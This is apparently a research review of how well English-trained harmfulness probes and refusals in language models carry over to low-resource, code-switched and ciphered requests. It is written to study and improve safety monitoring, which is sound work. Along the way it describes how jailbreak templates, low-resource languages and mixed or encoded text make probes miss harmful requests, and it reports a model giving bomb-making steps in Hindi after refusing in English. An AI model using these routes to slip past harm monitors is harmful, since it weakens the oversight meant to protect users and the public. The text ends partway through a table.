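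Qwen and Aya agree, so a quirk of one model is an unlikely explanation. But both models received the same translations, so a problem with the prompts could still explain the result. Bad translation may especially affect XSTest because its safe prompts often depend on a figure of speech or a word's second meaning. A literal translation of "killing time" could be nonsense or sound violent, and the "safe" label might then be wrong.

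### What else differs between the easy and hard conditions

Balani and Panda describe XSTest incorrectly. They call its 200 contrast prompts "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones" and the other 250 its "remaining safe prompts", which would make all 450 safe. XSTest actually has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Because the counts match, they probably used the right labels and described them wrongly. If so, the AUROCs are unaffected, but if they used only safe prompts, their hard condition doesn't measure harm at all. Publishing the labelled prompts would show which is true.

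They also say that the two conditions "differ only in how surface form separates from meaning", but the harmful prompts change too, from AdvBench commands to XSTest questions, and so do the probe's training examples. The scores could therefore be lower partly because the harm in XSTest's unsafe prompts is less obvious. One could check this by pairing each set of harmful prompts with each set of harmless ones and scoring all four combinations with the same probe at the same layer. If, in Amharic, the probe separated XSTest's unsafe prompts from Alpaca instructions but not from XSTest's safe prompts, the harmless prompts would be the cause of the lower scores.

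The hard probe also reads a later layer than the easy probe, layer 23 instead of 13 (of 28) in Qwen and layer 20 instead of 3 (of 32) in Aya. Late layers tend to be more language-specific, so an English probe might transfer worse at layer 23 whichever negatives it was trained with. This explanation fits Aya less well, because layer 20 comes before the last 30% of its layers, where Park and colleagues found the strongest bias towards one language. The published results can't separate the effect of the negatives from the effect of depth.

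Balani and Panda already have activations from every layer, so they could test this without running the models again by reporting the AUROC of both conditions at every layer, including easy negatives at layer 23 and hard negatives at layer 13. If Amharic also did badly with easy negatives at layer 23, depth would explain much of the drop. If it did badly with hard negatives at both layers, depth would matter little.

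An English probe could also rely on signs that the model is about to refuse. Balani and Panda say that their probe targets harm rather than refusal, but they read activations at the last token of the chat format, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether a refusal is coming. At layer 23, the probe could separate XSTest's two classes partly because Qwen is about to refuse one and answer the other. That cue would be missing in Amharic, where Qwen refuses almost no harmful requests.

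The hard-negative AUROCs roughly follow the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured in Qwen on other prompts. Both are lowest in Amharic, followed by Swahili and then Hindi, and highest in Arabic, Mandarin, French and Spanish. But refusal and harm detection could both weaken in languages where the model was trained on less text, so the match doesn't show that the probe detects refusal.

Repeating the test at the last token of the request itself would help, as would repeating it on an "abliterated" copy of Qwen, whose weights have been edited to remove refusal. Llorente-Saguer found that such editing changed a probe's English AUROC by at most 0.003 in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. But that probe used all the tokens of the request, so it may depend less on refusal than Balani and Panda's does.

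### Recognising the training prompts

Balani and Panda also test the hard probe on translations of its own training prompts. Recognising individual prompts may help the hard probe more than it helped the easy one.

An extreme case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the model represents nothing about harm, and each English prompt's activation is random noise, independent in each of D coordinates. A direction computed from the means of 200 prompts labelled harmful and 250 labelled harmless still points slightly towards each "harmful" training prompt, because that prompt is part of the average. If ρ is the correlation between a prompt's activation and its translation's, the AUROC on the translations is approximately:

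Φ(ρ √(D (1/200 + 1/250) / 2))

With D = 3,584, as in Qwen, this gives:

| Correlation between prompt and translation | AUROC on translated training prompts | AUROC on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

This probe knows nothing about harm, yet its scores resemble those for French, Hindi, Swahili and Amharic.

The real probe must have learned something more general, because its English AUROC of 0.997 comes from prompts held out of training. Real noise also varies in far fewer independent dimensions, and with 300 dimensions even a correlation of 1 would give an AUROC of only 0.88. But a fall in AUROC from French to Amharic could partly mean that the probe recognises fewer of its training prompts. The easy condition would not show this, because broad differences between AdvBench and Alpaca already separate the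 classes.

Even the English figure may be too high. With ordinary cross-validation, the training set contains other prompts of the same XSTest type as a test prompt, so a probe can learn that questions about definitions or historical events are usually safe. Tsatsos avoided this by sorting the prompts into eight groups, each containing one or two safe types and their unsafe contrasts, and holding out a whole group at a time. The English AUROCs were then 0.878 to 0.931 for the base models and 0.899 to 0.951 for probes trained directly on the instruction-tuned versions. Tsatsos used different models and averaged over the last eight tokens, so the comparison with 0.997 isn't exact, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training on the same prompt types raises the score. A text-only classifier scored 0.728 in the same test, so wording alone still partly predicts which XSTest prompts are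 safe.

Balani and Panda could combine this grouping with translation by training on seven English groups, choosing the layer using only those groups, and testing on translations of the eighth. That would probably lower the high-resource scores and could narrow the gap between tiers. It would be unlikely to raise the Amharic score, because recognising training prompts can only have helped there. This problem therefore casts less doubt on the near-chance Amharic result than on the claim that performance declines steadily from tier to tier.

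### A weak probe or a weak representation

Balani and Panda didn't train a probe in the target language, so they can't tell whether the harmfulness signal there is weak or just in a different direction. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that "the harmfulness representation itself degrades with language resource level".

The results on English matched pairs are a reason not to infer too much from a failed probe. In *The Entanglement Wall*, directions learned from AdvBench and Alpaca ranked the pairs poorly, while classifiers trained on pairs ranked them almost perfectly using the same models. The Swahili probes that Ifebi and colleagues trained on matched prompts also did better than Balani and Panda's English probe, with AUROCs of at least 0.85 in Qwen2.5-7B. Those probes may have partly learned which words tend to be replaced, but their results suggest that the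 English probe does worse in Swahili partly because it uses the wrong direction.

The missing test is to train an Amharic probe on translated XSTest groups and test it on a group it has not seen. An AUROC near 0.9 would show that the classes are separable and that the English direction is the problem. An AUROC near 0.56 would point to either a weak representation at that layer or translations that blurred the difference between safe and unsafe prompts. Native speakers would have to check the prompts to tell which.

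Harm directions can still align across languages when harmful prompts are matched with similar harmless ones. Kompella and Mahajan found closely aligned directions in Sarvam-30B using malicious requests paired with benign ones, though only in languages its developers built it for.

### Why moving the threshold can't restore the ranking

The dispute with Aziz and colleagues matters in practice because their simple fix, resetting the threshold, can correct shifted scores but not a ranking in which many harmless prompts score above harmful ones.

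The rough estimates below come from Qwen's hard-negative AUROCs. They assume that scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread and that the operator chooses the best threshold for each language.

| Language | AUROC | Halfway threshold: harmful caught | Halfway threshold: harmless flagged | Harmful caught when 1% of harmless are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.993 | 96% | 4% | 87% |
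| Hindi | 0.931 | 85% | 15% | 41% |
| Swahili | 0.786 | 71% | 29% | 11% |
| Amharic | 0.561 | 54% | 46% | 2% |

Even in Hindi, the probe looks much worse on these requests than its AUROC suggests. More labelled examples would help an operator find the best threshold for Amharic, but even that threshold wouldn't be useful. The operator would need a different probe direction, layer or token, or a better model.

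Aziz and colleagues can still argue that many low-resource failures don't come from a complete absence of harmfulness information. The new results support this for Swahili and Telugu, where the English probe separates harmful from harmless prompts with similar wording better than chance. Aziz and colleagues tested on different prompts from those used to compute their direction, so their AUROCs can't come from recognising training prompts. Adding the direction to a model's activations also makes it refuse many harmful low-resource requests that it would otherwise answer. But a signal for dangerous topics might be enough to do that, and their test for unwanted refusals may not reveal this because it used PolyRefuse's clearly harmless prompts.

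Balani and Panda's results show that a high AUROC on such prompts doesn't necessarily mean the representation of harm is intact, and that resetting the threshold may not be enough in low-resource languages. Balani and Panda didn't test Gemma or Llama, so their results don't establish that a reset fails in every model.

Easy negatives still matter for a monitor in use because most requests are easy to recognise as harmless. Suppose that 1% of harmless requests sound dangerous, and that a monitor flags 40% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate would be about 0.5%, which an operator might accept. But about four fifths of the false alarms would come from that 1% of requests, many of them sent by people such as security researchers, whose legitimate work involves dangerous topics.

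## Why detection weakens in low-resource languages

A shortage of training text can make a probe fail only indirectly, for example because the model doesn't understand the request, words are split into too many tokens, or test prompts lost their meaning in translation. These causes need different fixes, and if the cause is bad translation, the measured failure is partly an artefact of the test. Balani and Panda checked whether translation quality or token splitting explained their English probe's collapse on hard negatives.

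### Damaged translations

Balani and Panda translated their hard-negative prompts back into English with the same NLLB-200 model that had produced the translations, and compared the results with the originals. They scored the match with chrF, which counts shared runs of one to six characters. Let P be the share of the back-translation's runs that also occur in the original, averaged over the six lengths, and R the share of the original's runs that occur in the back-translation. The standard version gives more weight to R:

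chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

Languages with similar chrF scores (100 is a perfect match) lose different amounts of AUROC between the easy and hard conditions. If poor translation caused the collapse, they should lose similar amounts.

| Language | chrF | AUROC drop, Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC drop, Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.208 | 0.173 |
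| Mandarin | 62.4 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 0.204 | 0.216 |

Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all have a chrF near 68, but in Qwen, detection drops about five times as much for Telugu as for Arabic and eleven times as much as for Vietnamese. Mandarin and Swahili, a pair Balani and Panda don't discuss, also have similar chrF scores but different drops.

Across all nine languages, chrF and the drop in Qwen correlate at −0.751. Much of this comes from Amharic, which has both the lowest chrF (55.5) and the largest drop (0.416). Without Amharic, the correlation is −0.459 and no longer statistically significant. With eight languages, only a correlation beyond about ±0.71 would be significant, so translation quality may still matter.

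A more serious limitation is that chrF measures overlap in spelling, not meaning. If "How do I kill a person?" comes back as "How do I help a person?", chrF is 57 even though the harm is gone. "How can I murder someone?" keeps the harm but scores only 21. Average scores between 55 and 77 could therefore come from rewording that preserves meaning, from changes that make the prompts' labels wrong, or from both.

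Round-trip translation can also hide errors. If NLLB translates a figure of speech word for word, a safe question may sound violent in Telugu, but translating it back word for word restores the English idiom, so the translation scores well. Conversely, a good translation scores badly if the model makes mistakes when translating back into English.

Speakers of the language can catch such errors. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, found that some systems translated the company name "Future Shop" into Hindi as "shop of the future". They then checked 600 translated question-and-answer pairs by hand and judged about nine in ten correct. For XSTest, speakers would also need to check whether translation changed any question from safe to unsafe, or the reverse. Until someone does this, bad translation could plausibly explain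 part of the Amharic result. It is a less likely explanation for Telugu, unless the Telugu translations have many more errors that chrF misses.

### Words split into many tokens

Tokenizer fertility is the average number of tokens a model's tokenizer produces per word of the English original. In Qwen, it ranges from 1.07 for Mandarin to 8.19 for Telugu, so an eight-word English question becomes about 9 tokens in Mandarin and 66 in Telugu. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) hypothesizes that models link safety concepts only weakly to words split into many tokens.

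Splitting a dangerous word into fragments could weaken a probe because the model must use some of its layers to assemble the fragments into a word before the last token can pick up the word's meaning. The last token does this through attention, which averages over tokens using weights that add up to 1.

Suppose every token has equal weight in the average. In a question of eight single-token words, one dangerous word contributes 1/8 of the average. If the tokenizer splits every word into eight fragments, the dangerous word's fragments together contribute 8/64, which is still 1/8. But if only the last fragment carries the word's full meaning, that meaning contributes just 1/64. Splitting therefore dilutes the signal only if the meaning ends up in a few fragments and attention doesn't concentrate on them. Trained models do concentrate their attention, so the real loss should be smaller than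 in this example.

Tokenizer fertility correlates with the AUROC drop at 0.592 in Qwen (p = 0.093) and 0.720 in Aya (p = 0.029). Individual languages fit this trend less well. In Qwen, Hindi and Amharic have similar fertility (5.34 and 5.16), but AUROC drops by 0.069 for Hindi and 0.416 for Amharic. Telugu has by far the highest fertility, but its AUROC drops only half as much as Amharic's.

The Hindi exception is weaker than Balani and Panda suggest. In Aya, Hindi's fertility is 3.93, less than half of Amharic's 8.06, so a fertility explanation would predict its small drop there. They also describe Amharic's fertility as the second-highest in both models, which contradicts their figure for Hindi in Qwen.

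### What nine languages can show

Balani and Panda tried to separate resource tier, chrF and fertility with partial correlations. A partial correlation measures how two quantities vary together after removing what the control variables predict linearly. To test whether a partial correlation r differs from zero, one computes:

t = r √(n − 2 − k) / √(1 − r²)

Here n is the number of languages, k is the number of controls, and n − 2 − k is the degrees of freedom. The reported p-values all match seven degrees of freedom, which is right for nine languages and no controls. One control leaves six, and two leave five. Recalculating with the right number gives:

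| Partial correlation with the AUROC drop | Model | r | Reported p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource tier, controlling for chrF | Qwen | 0.695 | 0.038 | 0.056 |
| Resource tier, controlling for chrF | Aya | 0.709 | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| Resource tier, controlling for chrF and fertility | Qwen | 0.280 | 0.465 | 0.54 |
| Resource tier, controlling for chrF and fertility | Aya | 0.419 | 0.261 | 0.35 |
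| Fertility, controlling for chrF and resource tier | Qwen | 0.558 | 0.118 | 0.19 |
| Fertility, controlling for chrF and resource tier | Aya | 0.547 | 0.128 | 0.20 |

After the correction, the p-value for the tier effect is just above the usual 0.05 threshold in Qwen and just below it in Aya. That small difference matters little, but the evidence that tier matters beyond translation quality is weaker than the paper implies. The Aya result also isn't independent confirmation, because both models received the same translations into the same nine languages.

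Controlling for tokenizer fertility (the average number of tokens per word) considerably shrinks the effect of resource tier. But with five degrees of freedom, a partial correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the analysis is too small to show whether fertility causes the collapse in detection or just accompanies scarce training data.

The same confound affects larger comparisons. *The Token Tax* (2025) relates fertility to accuracy on exam-style questions in African languages and others, using ten models and five subjects. Higher fertility was associated with lower accuracy in all 50 regressions, and the association was statistically significant in 24. The paper warns, however, that the pattern probably reflects training data as well as tokenization.

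*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) separates the two better, with 30 languages. It measures a direction's length in each language and its cosine with the English version. The direction is associated with a model's assistant persona, not harm, but both properties also matter for a harm direction. Fertility, measured here per character, correlates with length at −0.755 and with cosine at −0.875. With each language's share of Common Crawl controlled for, fertility no longer predicts length (p = 0.544) but still predicts cosine (p = 0.005), while Common Crawl share predicts both.

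If harm directions behave like the persona direction, scarce data would weaken the harm signal, and both scarce data and token splitting would rotate the harm direction away from the English one. This is only an analogy, since the persona direction could depend on training in ways that harm directions don't.

High fertility doesn't always come from scarce data, however. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) reports that giving the tokenizer more Nepali text to learn from hardly reduced fertility in Nepali, because the limit came from an earlier step that cuts text into chunks before the tokenizer forms tokens. Hindi uses the same script as Nepali, so its fertility in Qwen might be high for the same reason, even if Qwen had enough Hindi text to learn what the words mean.

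A researcher could isolate the effect of splitting by cutting the words of XSTest's English prompts into shorter tokens than the tokenizer normally chooses, then applying the same probe. The model's knowledge of English wouldn't change, so a large fall in AUROC would suggest that splitting itself weakens detection. However, some of the fall might occur because the model has rarely processed English words split that way.

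### Evidence that doesn't reach the last token

A last-token probe can also fail when information about harm is present at earlier tokens but missing from the last one. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, looked for this in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Doda trained probes on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, which add role play or other text meant to get past a model's safeguards.

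| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped requests caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Safe XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Doda could locate the original request inside the longer prompt for 279 of the wrapped requests that the probes missed. In each case, the same probe gave a high score somewhere within the original request. These highest scores averaged 0.946 to 0.998, depending on the model, while the scores at the last token averaged 0.12 to 0.17.

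High scores at individual tokens in missed harmful requests are weak evidence that the probes detected harm, because harmless prompts also score highly at some token. When Doda used each prompt's highest token score, the probes flagged every wrapped request but also every safe XSTest prompt. In Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 in both the safe prompts and the missed harmful requests.

Better evidence comes from a method that uses the whole sequence of activations over the user's text. Doda fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Such models describe how a sequence moves between a few unobserved states. The detector flags a new prompt if the harmful-prompt model fits it better by a large enough margin. It caught 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged only 6% to 15% of the safe XSTest prompts. So the earlier tokens contain useful information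 that the last-token probes miss, although the detector also differs from the probes in other ways.

Doda reports no tests outside English. In English, the problem seems to occur only when a jailbreak template surrounds the harmful request. In samples of plain harmful requests, the probes still caught 90% to 100% at the last token. Balani and Panda's prompts are one-sentence questions, which resemble those plain requests more than jailbreaks. Doda's explanation can account for the Telugu result only if splitting a short question into dozens of fragments hides its harm in much the same way as a jailbreak template does.

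Running the sequence detector on Telugu prompts would be a reasonable test, but prompt length could distort the results. Longer XSTest prompts tended to get higher harm scores, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48. Since Telugu prompts can have several times as many tokens as English ones, a threshold set on English prompts might flag safe Telugu prompts just for being long.

### Whether the model understands the request

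A model can't reliably judge the harm in a request it doesn't understand. This could also explain why the problem didn't show up in tests with easy negatives. Recognising one familiar word, perhaps a borrowed name for a weapon, might be enough to tell an AdvBench prompt from an Alpaca instruction, but telling a safe XSTest question from an unsafe one requires understanding more of the sentence.

Aziz and colleagues attribute this explanation to earlier work, including *The Hidden Space of Safety* (Verma and Bharadwaj, 2025), and call it incomplete. Verma and Bharadwaj gave seven models 5,000 sentences, half of them toxic, in each of English, Hindi, Chinese and German. Where possible, they compared each model before and after preference tuning, in which a model learns from people's choices between replies.

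When Llama-2-7B's final-layer activations are reduced to their two main dimensions, the share of the remaining variation that lies between the toxic and non-toxic groups shows how well the two are separated. Tuning raised this share by about 60 percentage points in English, from 0.81% to 61.20%, but by only about 20 points in Hindi, 10 in Chinese and 27 in German.

These results are better evidence about safety training than about understanding. Before tuning, toxic and non-toxic English sentences overlapped almost completely on this measure, although the model had learned mostly from English text. So overlap in Hindi doesn't necessarily mean that a model fails to understand Hindi. In an example from Verma and Bharadwaj, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain bomb-making in English but gave detailed steps when they asked in Hindi, which suggests that it understood Hindi well.

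Another test by Verma and Bharadwaj is closer to the hard-negative comparison. It uses toxic sentences and non-toxic versions that often differ by only one or two tokens. The two groups stayed separate in English, but in Hindi neither version of Llama-2 separated them clearly in a low-dimensional plot. A probe might still find a difference that the plot doesn't show. Verma and Bharadwaj class all three of their non-English languages as medium-resource, so their results can't show what happens in Amharic or Swahili.

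*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* covers low-resource languages, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the models' representations, harmful prompts lie closer to harmless ones in these languages than in English, and the size of this difference correlates strongly with how often attacks succeed. This supports the idea that weak separation contributes to missing refusals, but the weak separation could come from the models' poor understanding of these languages or from safety training that didn't carry over to them.

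Datta and colleagues asked four models factual and exam-style questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and trained small classifiers on internal signals to predict whether the answer was wrong. When they trained and tested a classifier in the same language, its performance fell much less than the model's accuracy did. On questions about capitals, accuracy fell by an average of 64% from its English level in Bengali and 66% in Urdu, while the AUROC of classifiers trained on activations fell by 6% and 11%.

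Those percentages exaggerate the contrast a little, because accuracy on open questions can fall to zero, while a detector that guesses at random still has an AUROC of 0.5. A classifier that falls from the English average of 0.79 to chance loses only 37%. In Urdu, the 11% fall removes about 30% of the classifier's advantage over chance, which is still less than the fall in accuracy.

Balani and Panda cite this work as evidence that internal signals don't automatically degrade in low-resource languages. But they trained their own probe only on English, and Datta and colleagues' detectors transferred badly when trained that way. The figures below are for capitals, using classifiers that take the models' attention scores as input. The English-only column is approximate because Datta and colleagues report it as percentage drops.

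| Test language | Trained in that language | Trained on English only | Trained on all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | about 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | about 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | about 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | about 0.5 | 0.67 |

Each language had a hallucination signal, but a classifier trained on English largely missed it, even in German. The same could be true of harm in Swahili or Telugu, although a model may represent its own uncertainty quite differently from the content of a request.

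None of these studies checks whether the model understood each prompt. A researcher could ask the model to translate every test prompt into English, have a speaker of the language mark which translations preserve the request, and compute AUROC on only those prompts. If the Amharic probe did well on them, poor understanding would explain much of the failure. If it did no better, the cause would probably be how the model represents harm in Amharic, or the English direction itself.

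### Local wording in four African languages

Literal translation also leaves out how people actually phrase requests. A model might detect harm in a translated English sentence but miss it in a local idiom. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, tests this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

The LoDNA dataset is based on Do-Not-Answer, a collection of English questions that a responsible model should decline. Native speakers corrected Google Translate's versions of the questions, then rewrote each one to sound natural in their community while keeping its harmful intent, and checked one another's work. LoDNA pairs the literal translations with the localised versions. Its Twi portion also includes prompts adapted from English ones collected from local communities.

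Some rewrites change only a little. In one Swahili example, the two versions of a request for help opening a fake bank account differ only in the word for "fake". Other rewrites change more, but small edits like this make it less surprising that the two versions have similar activations.

Oppong and colleagues compared the difference between harmful and safe prompts in English with the same difference in the literal and localised versions, at layer 16 of each model. The table shows the share of the English difference that each version retains, with the literal figure first.

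| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Localising the prompts changes the share by at most about 3 percentage points. Literal translations already retain almost nothing outside Swahili in Llama, so local wording can't be the main reason for the loss at this layer. Native speakers had corrected these translations, so bad translation of the harmful prompts is also an unlikely explanation.

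The safe prompts are a bigger concern. Oppong and colleagues took them from a prompt-safety dataset in English, parallel sentences in Twi, and instruction collections in the other three languages. The difference between harmful and safe prompts therefore also includes a difference in the kind of text, which varies by language. This could push the African-language vectors away from the English one even if the model represented harm identically in every language. Translating one set of safe prompts into all four African languages would remove the problem.

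Native speakers also read the models' replies, some of which suggest that the model hadn't understood the prompt. Qwen answered one Twi prompt in French, saying the prompt seemed to be in Wolof, and answered an Amharic prompt in Chinese. Mistral replied to another Amharic prompt with strings that aren't Amharic words. The evidence for Swahili is less clear. Oppong and colleagues say in their main text that Mistral clearly understood a request to find a buyer for stolen goods and complied with it. But according to the note beside that example, Mistral failed to understand the literal version of the request and had limited understanding of the localised one.

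Oppong and colleagues' refusal figures also need careful interpretation. On average, the models assigned a probability of 1.05% to a standard refusal after literal prompts and 1.15% after localised ones. The researchers conclude that the models fail to start a refusal in over 98.8% of cases, but their measure counts only a list of fixed phrases. Llama's reply to the Swahili prompt about the fake account was that it was unable to open bank accounts, which might not match any phrase on the list. It is also hard to judge how low these probabilities are without an English figure for comparison.

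Oppong and colleagues trained an English probe that separated harmful from safe English prompts almost perfectly on validation data. For the African languages, they report only the probe's average confidence on harmful prompts. They treat a low average, as in Twi and Hausa, as a sign that the model represents harm in that language separately from harm in English, but the average would also be low if the probe's scores were shifted down for all prompts in that language.

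Suppose the scores for each group of prompts are normally distributed with standard deviation 2, and the probe estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful as σ(score).

| | Harmless mean score | Harmful mean score | Confidence at the harmful mean | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Another language, all scores shifted | −7 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Another language, ranking lost | −1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

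Confidence on harmful prompts falls from 0.95 to 0.27 in both cases, and only the harmless prompts tell them apart.

High probe confidence can also be misleading, as it was for the Amharic prompts in Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Mistral's probe also had fairly high confidence on harmful Swahili prompts, although the model's Swahili and English harm vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.15.

Oppong and colleagues already ran safe prompts in all four languages through the models to compute their difference vectors. They could report the probe's scores on these prompts without running the models again, which would show whether scores had shifted for a whole language or only for its harmful prompts. To test properly whether the probe ranks harmful prompts above safe ones, they would also need harmless questions worded like the harmful ones, written or checked by speakers of each language.

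## Code-switched, romanised and encoded requests

Most of these tests use prompts written in one language and its usual script, but people often type differently. Code-switching means mixing languages within one text. Romanisation means writing a language in Latin letters when it normally uses another script. A cipher replaces or rearranges the characters of a text by a fixed rule.

| Form | Example |
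|---|---|
| English | I am going to the market tomorrow |
| Hindi translation | मैं कल बाज़ार जा रहा हूँ |
| Code-switched | मैं कल market जा रहा हूँ |
| Romanised | main kal bazaar ja raha hoon |
| Code-switched and romanised | main kal market ja raha hoon |
| Cipher | J bn hpjoh up uif nbslfu upnpsspx |

The model has to process only one language in a plain translation, in a form common in its training text, but has to combine two in a code-switched sentence. Romanised Hindi has the same words as ordinary Hindi, but the tokenizer splits them into different tokens, and spellings vary from writer to writer. Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English, is typically both code-switched and romanised, and *Mind Your Language* (2018) describes it as having no fixed grammar or vocabulary. The cipher in the last row moves every letter one place along the alphabet. The underlying words and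 grammar are still English, but the tokenizer produces fragments that rarely occur together in ordinary text.

No published study appears to have tested an English-trained harmfulness probe on code-switched requests, such as those in Hinglish, so the evidence on them is indirect.

Some of the evidence concerns how models and text filters behave. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey, reports that in a 2024 red-teaming benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, models often complied with harmful requests in mixed languages that they would refuse in English. The effect can be small, though. In *SpeechJBB* (2026), which tests models on spoken requests, the average refusal rate was 81.54% for single-language requests and 79.32% for mixtures of English with another language. Models were most vulnerable to mixtures without English.

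*Going PLACES* (2026) tests text filters on code-mixed prompts that people wrote for image generators and on English versions of the same prompts. For 2.13% of all the prompts, a filter flagged the English version but not the mixed one. Many of the prompts were harmless, so the share of harmful prompts missed because of mixing could be considerably higher. Unlike probes, these filters read text rather than another model's activations.

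### What the offset picture predicts

In the simple model of transfer, every request in a language has the same offset m. The simplest guess for a mixture of English and another language L is a weighted average of the two offsets:

m_mix = λ m_E + (1 − λ) m_L

Here λ is 1 for an all-English request and 0 for one entirely in L. An English probe's scores should then shift by 1 − λ times the shift from a full translation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, translation lowered every score by 2.8, and the monitor missed all three harmful prompts. With λ = 0.5, their scores fall by 1.4, to 4.2, 3.6 and 2.2, so the monitor catches two of the three at the English threshold of 3.3.

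The language of the words that make a request harmful may matter more than their share of the text. If those words are in English, the model may represent the harm about as strongly as in an English request. The average harmful prompt in the example then scores 5.8 − 1.4 = 4.4, which is still above the threshold. If they are in a language where the harm signal is half as strong, the average score is only 1.9.

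Word order could also affect a probe that reads only the last token. If that token belongs to a Hindi word, its offset may be closer to Hindi's than expected from the overall mix of languages. The effect should be weaker at the last token of the chat format, which is the same in every prompt.

### Where mixed questions lie between their languages

Park and colleagues provide the best evidence on these predictions, although they used factual questions rather than harmful requests. They compared each question in English, in another language, and in two mixtures of those languages. "Who wrote 오만과 편견?" has English grammar and the Korean title of *Pride and Prejudice*, while "누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?" has Korean grammar and the English title. The set covers 955 English questions and nine other languages.

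They averaged each version's activations over all the tokens of the question. If c, e and l are these averages for the mixed, English and other-language versions, the anchor bias is:

(cos(c, e) − cos(c, l)) / (1 − μ)

The constant μ is the average cosine similarity between unrelated English questions at that layer. A positive anchor bias means the mixed question is closer to its English version. The bias averaged +0.246 for mixtures with English grammar and −0.320 for those with the other language's grammar, over the upper half of the layers in ten models.

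Park and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of vocabulary and word order, using Korean and three of the smaller models. For this check, they used a scale on which an all-English question is at 1 and an all-Korean question is at −1.

| Version of the question | Average anchor bias |
|---|---|
| English | 1.000 |
| English words in Korean-like order | 0.647 |
| Mixture with English grammar | 0.140 |
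| Mixture with Korean grammar | −0.625 |
| Korean words in English-like order | −0.876 |
| Korean | −1.000 |

Both mixtures lie between the two languages, as the offset picture predicts. However, the anchor bias is a difference between two similarities, so it can be near zero for a question far from both languages or halfway between them. The anchor bias therefore doesn't show that the offset is a weighted average.

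The table suggests that vocabulary affects anchor bias more than grammar does, although Park and colleagues write that the bias follows grammar "rather than lexical mix". Changing the word order never moves a question to the other language's side. Part of the apparent effect of grammar comes from vocabulary, because mixtures with English grammar have more English tokens (59% against 40%). Among mixtures with between 45% and 55% English tokens, the gap between the two grammars shrinks from 1.30 to 0.38 in Aya-Expanse-8B and from 1.74 to 0.55 in Qwen3.5-9B. The remaining gap is statistically significant, so grammar does have some effect of its own.

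The prediction about key words has had only a rough test. When the switched words were chosen for being informative, the anchor bias averaged −0.103, compared with −0.026 for randomly switched words. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and an informative word in a trivia question isn't necessarily like the word that makes a request harmful. The prediction about the last token remains untested because Park and colleagues averaged over the whole question. Repeating the comparison at the last token alone would test it.

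The proportion of English words isn't enough to predict where a mixture will lie. On average across models, Hindi mixtures were closer to English, while Korean, Bengali and Marathi mixtures were closer to the non-English language, whichever language supplied the grammar. The depth of the probe should also matter, since the bias is strongest in the late layers. Mixing could therefore affect Balani and Panda's hard-negative probe for Qwen2.5-7B, which reads a late layer, more than a probe in the middle layers.

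Mixing also made the models' answers worse than they were in English. Their average score for matching the reference answer was 14.8 out of 100 in English, 11.3 for mixtures with English grammar, 8.7 for mixtures with the other language's grammar and 6.7 entirely in the other language. If the lower scores mean the models understood the questions less well, mixing could weaken a harm signal as well as shift it.

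Park and colleagues could partly undo this loss. In the upper layers, they moved the activation h of each non-English token towards c, the average activation of the English tokens in the same question:

h ← (1 − α) h + α c

The scores rose in all 13 models tested, but by less than 2 points, and the gain was not statistically significant in two of them. A similar correction might bring a mixed request's harmfulness score closer to the score for the same request in English, but it could also remove evidence of harm in the non-English words.

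### Truthfulness probes on Hinglish

The closest test of a probe concerns truthfulness rather than harmfulness. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) trained linear probes on English or Hindi and tested them on Hinglish, using Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes predicted whether a model's answer to a question about a supplied passage was faithful or hallucinated.

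Singh made synthetic Hinglish from 2,242 Hindi passages with questions, using a dictionary to replace up to about 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones. The grammar and function words stayed Hindi. The probes read either the last token of the prompt or the last token of the answer. For each probe, Singh used the layer that worked best in its training language (layer numbers are in brackets below). The last column shows results for cross-validated probes trained on Hinglish.

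| Model | Token | Trained on English | Trained on Hindi | Trained on Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
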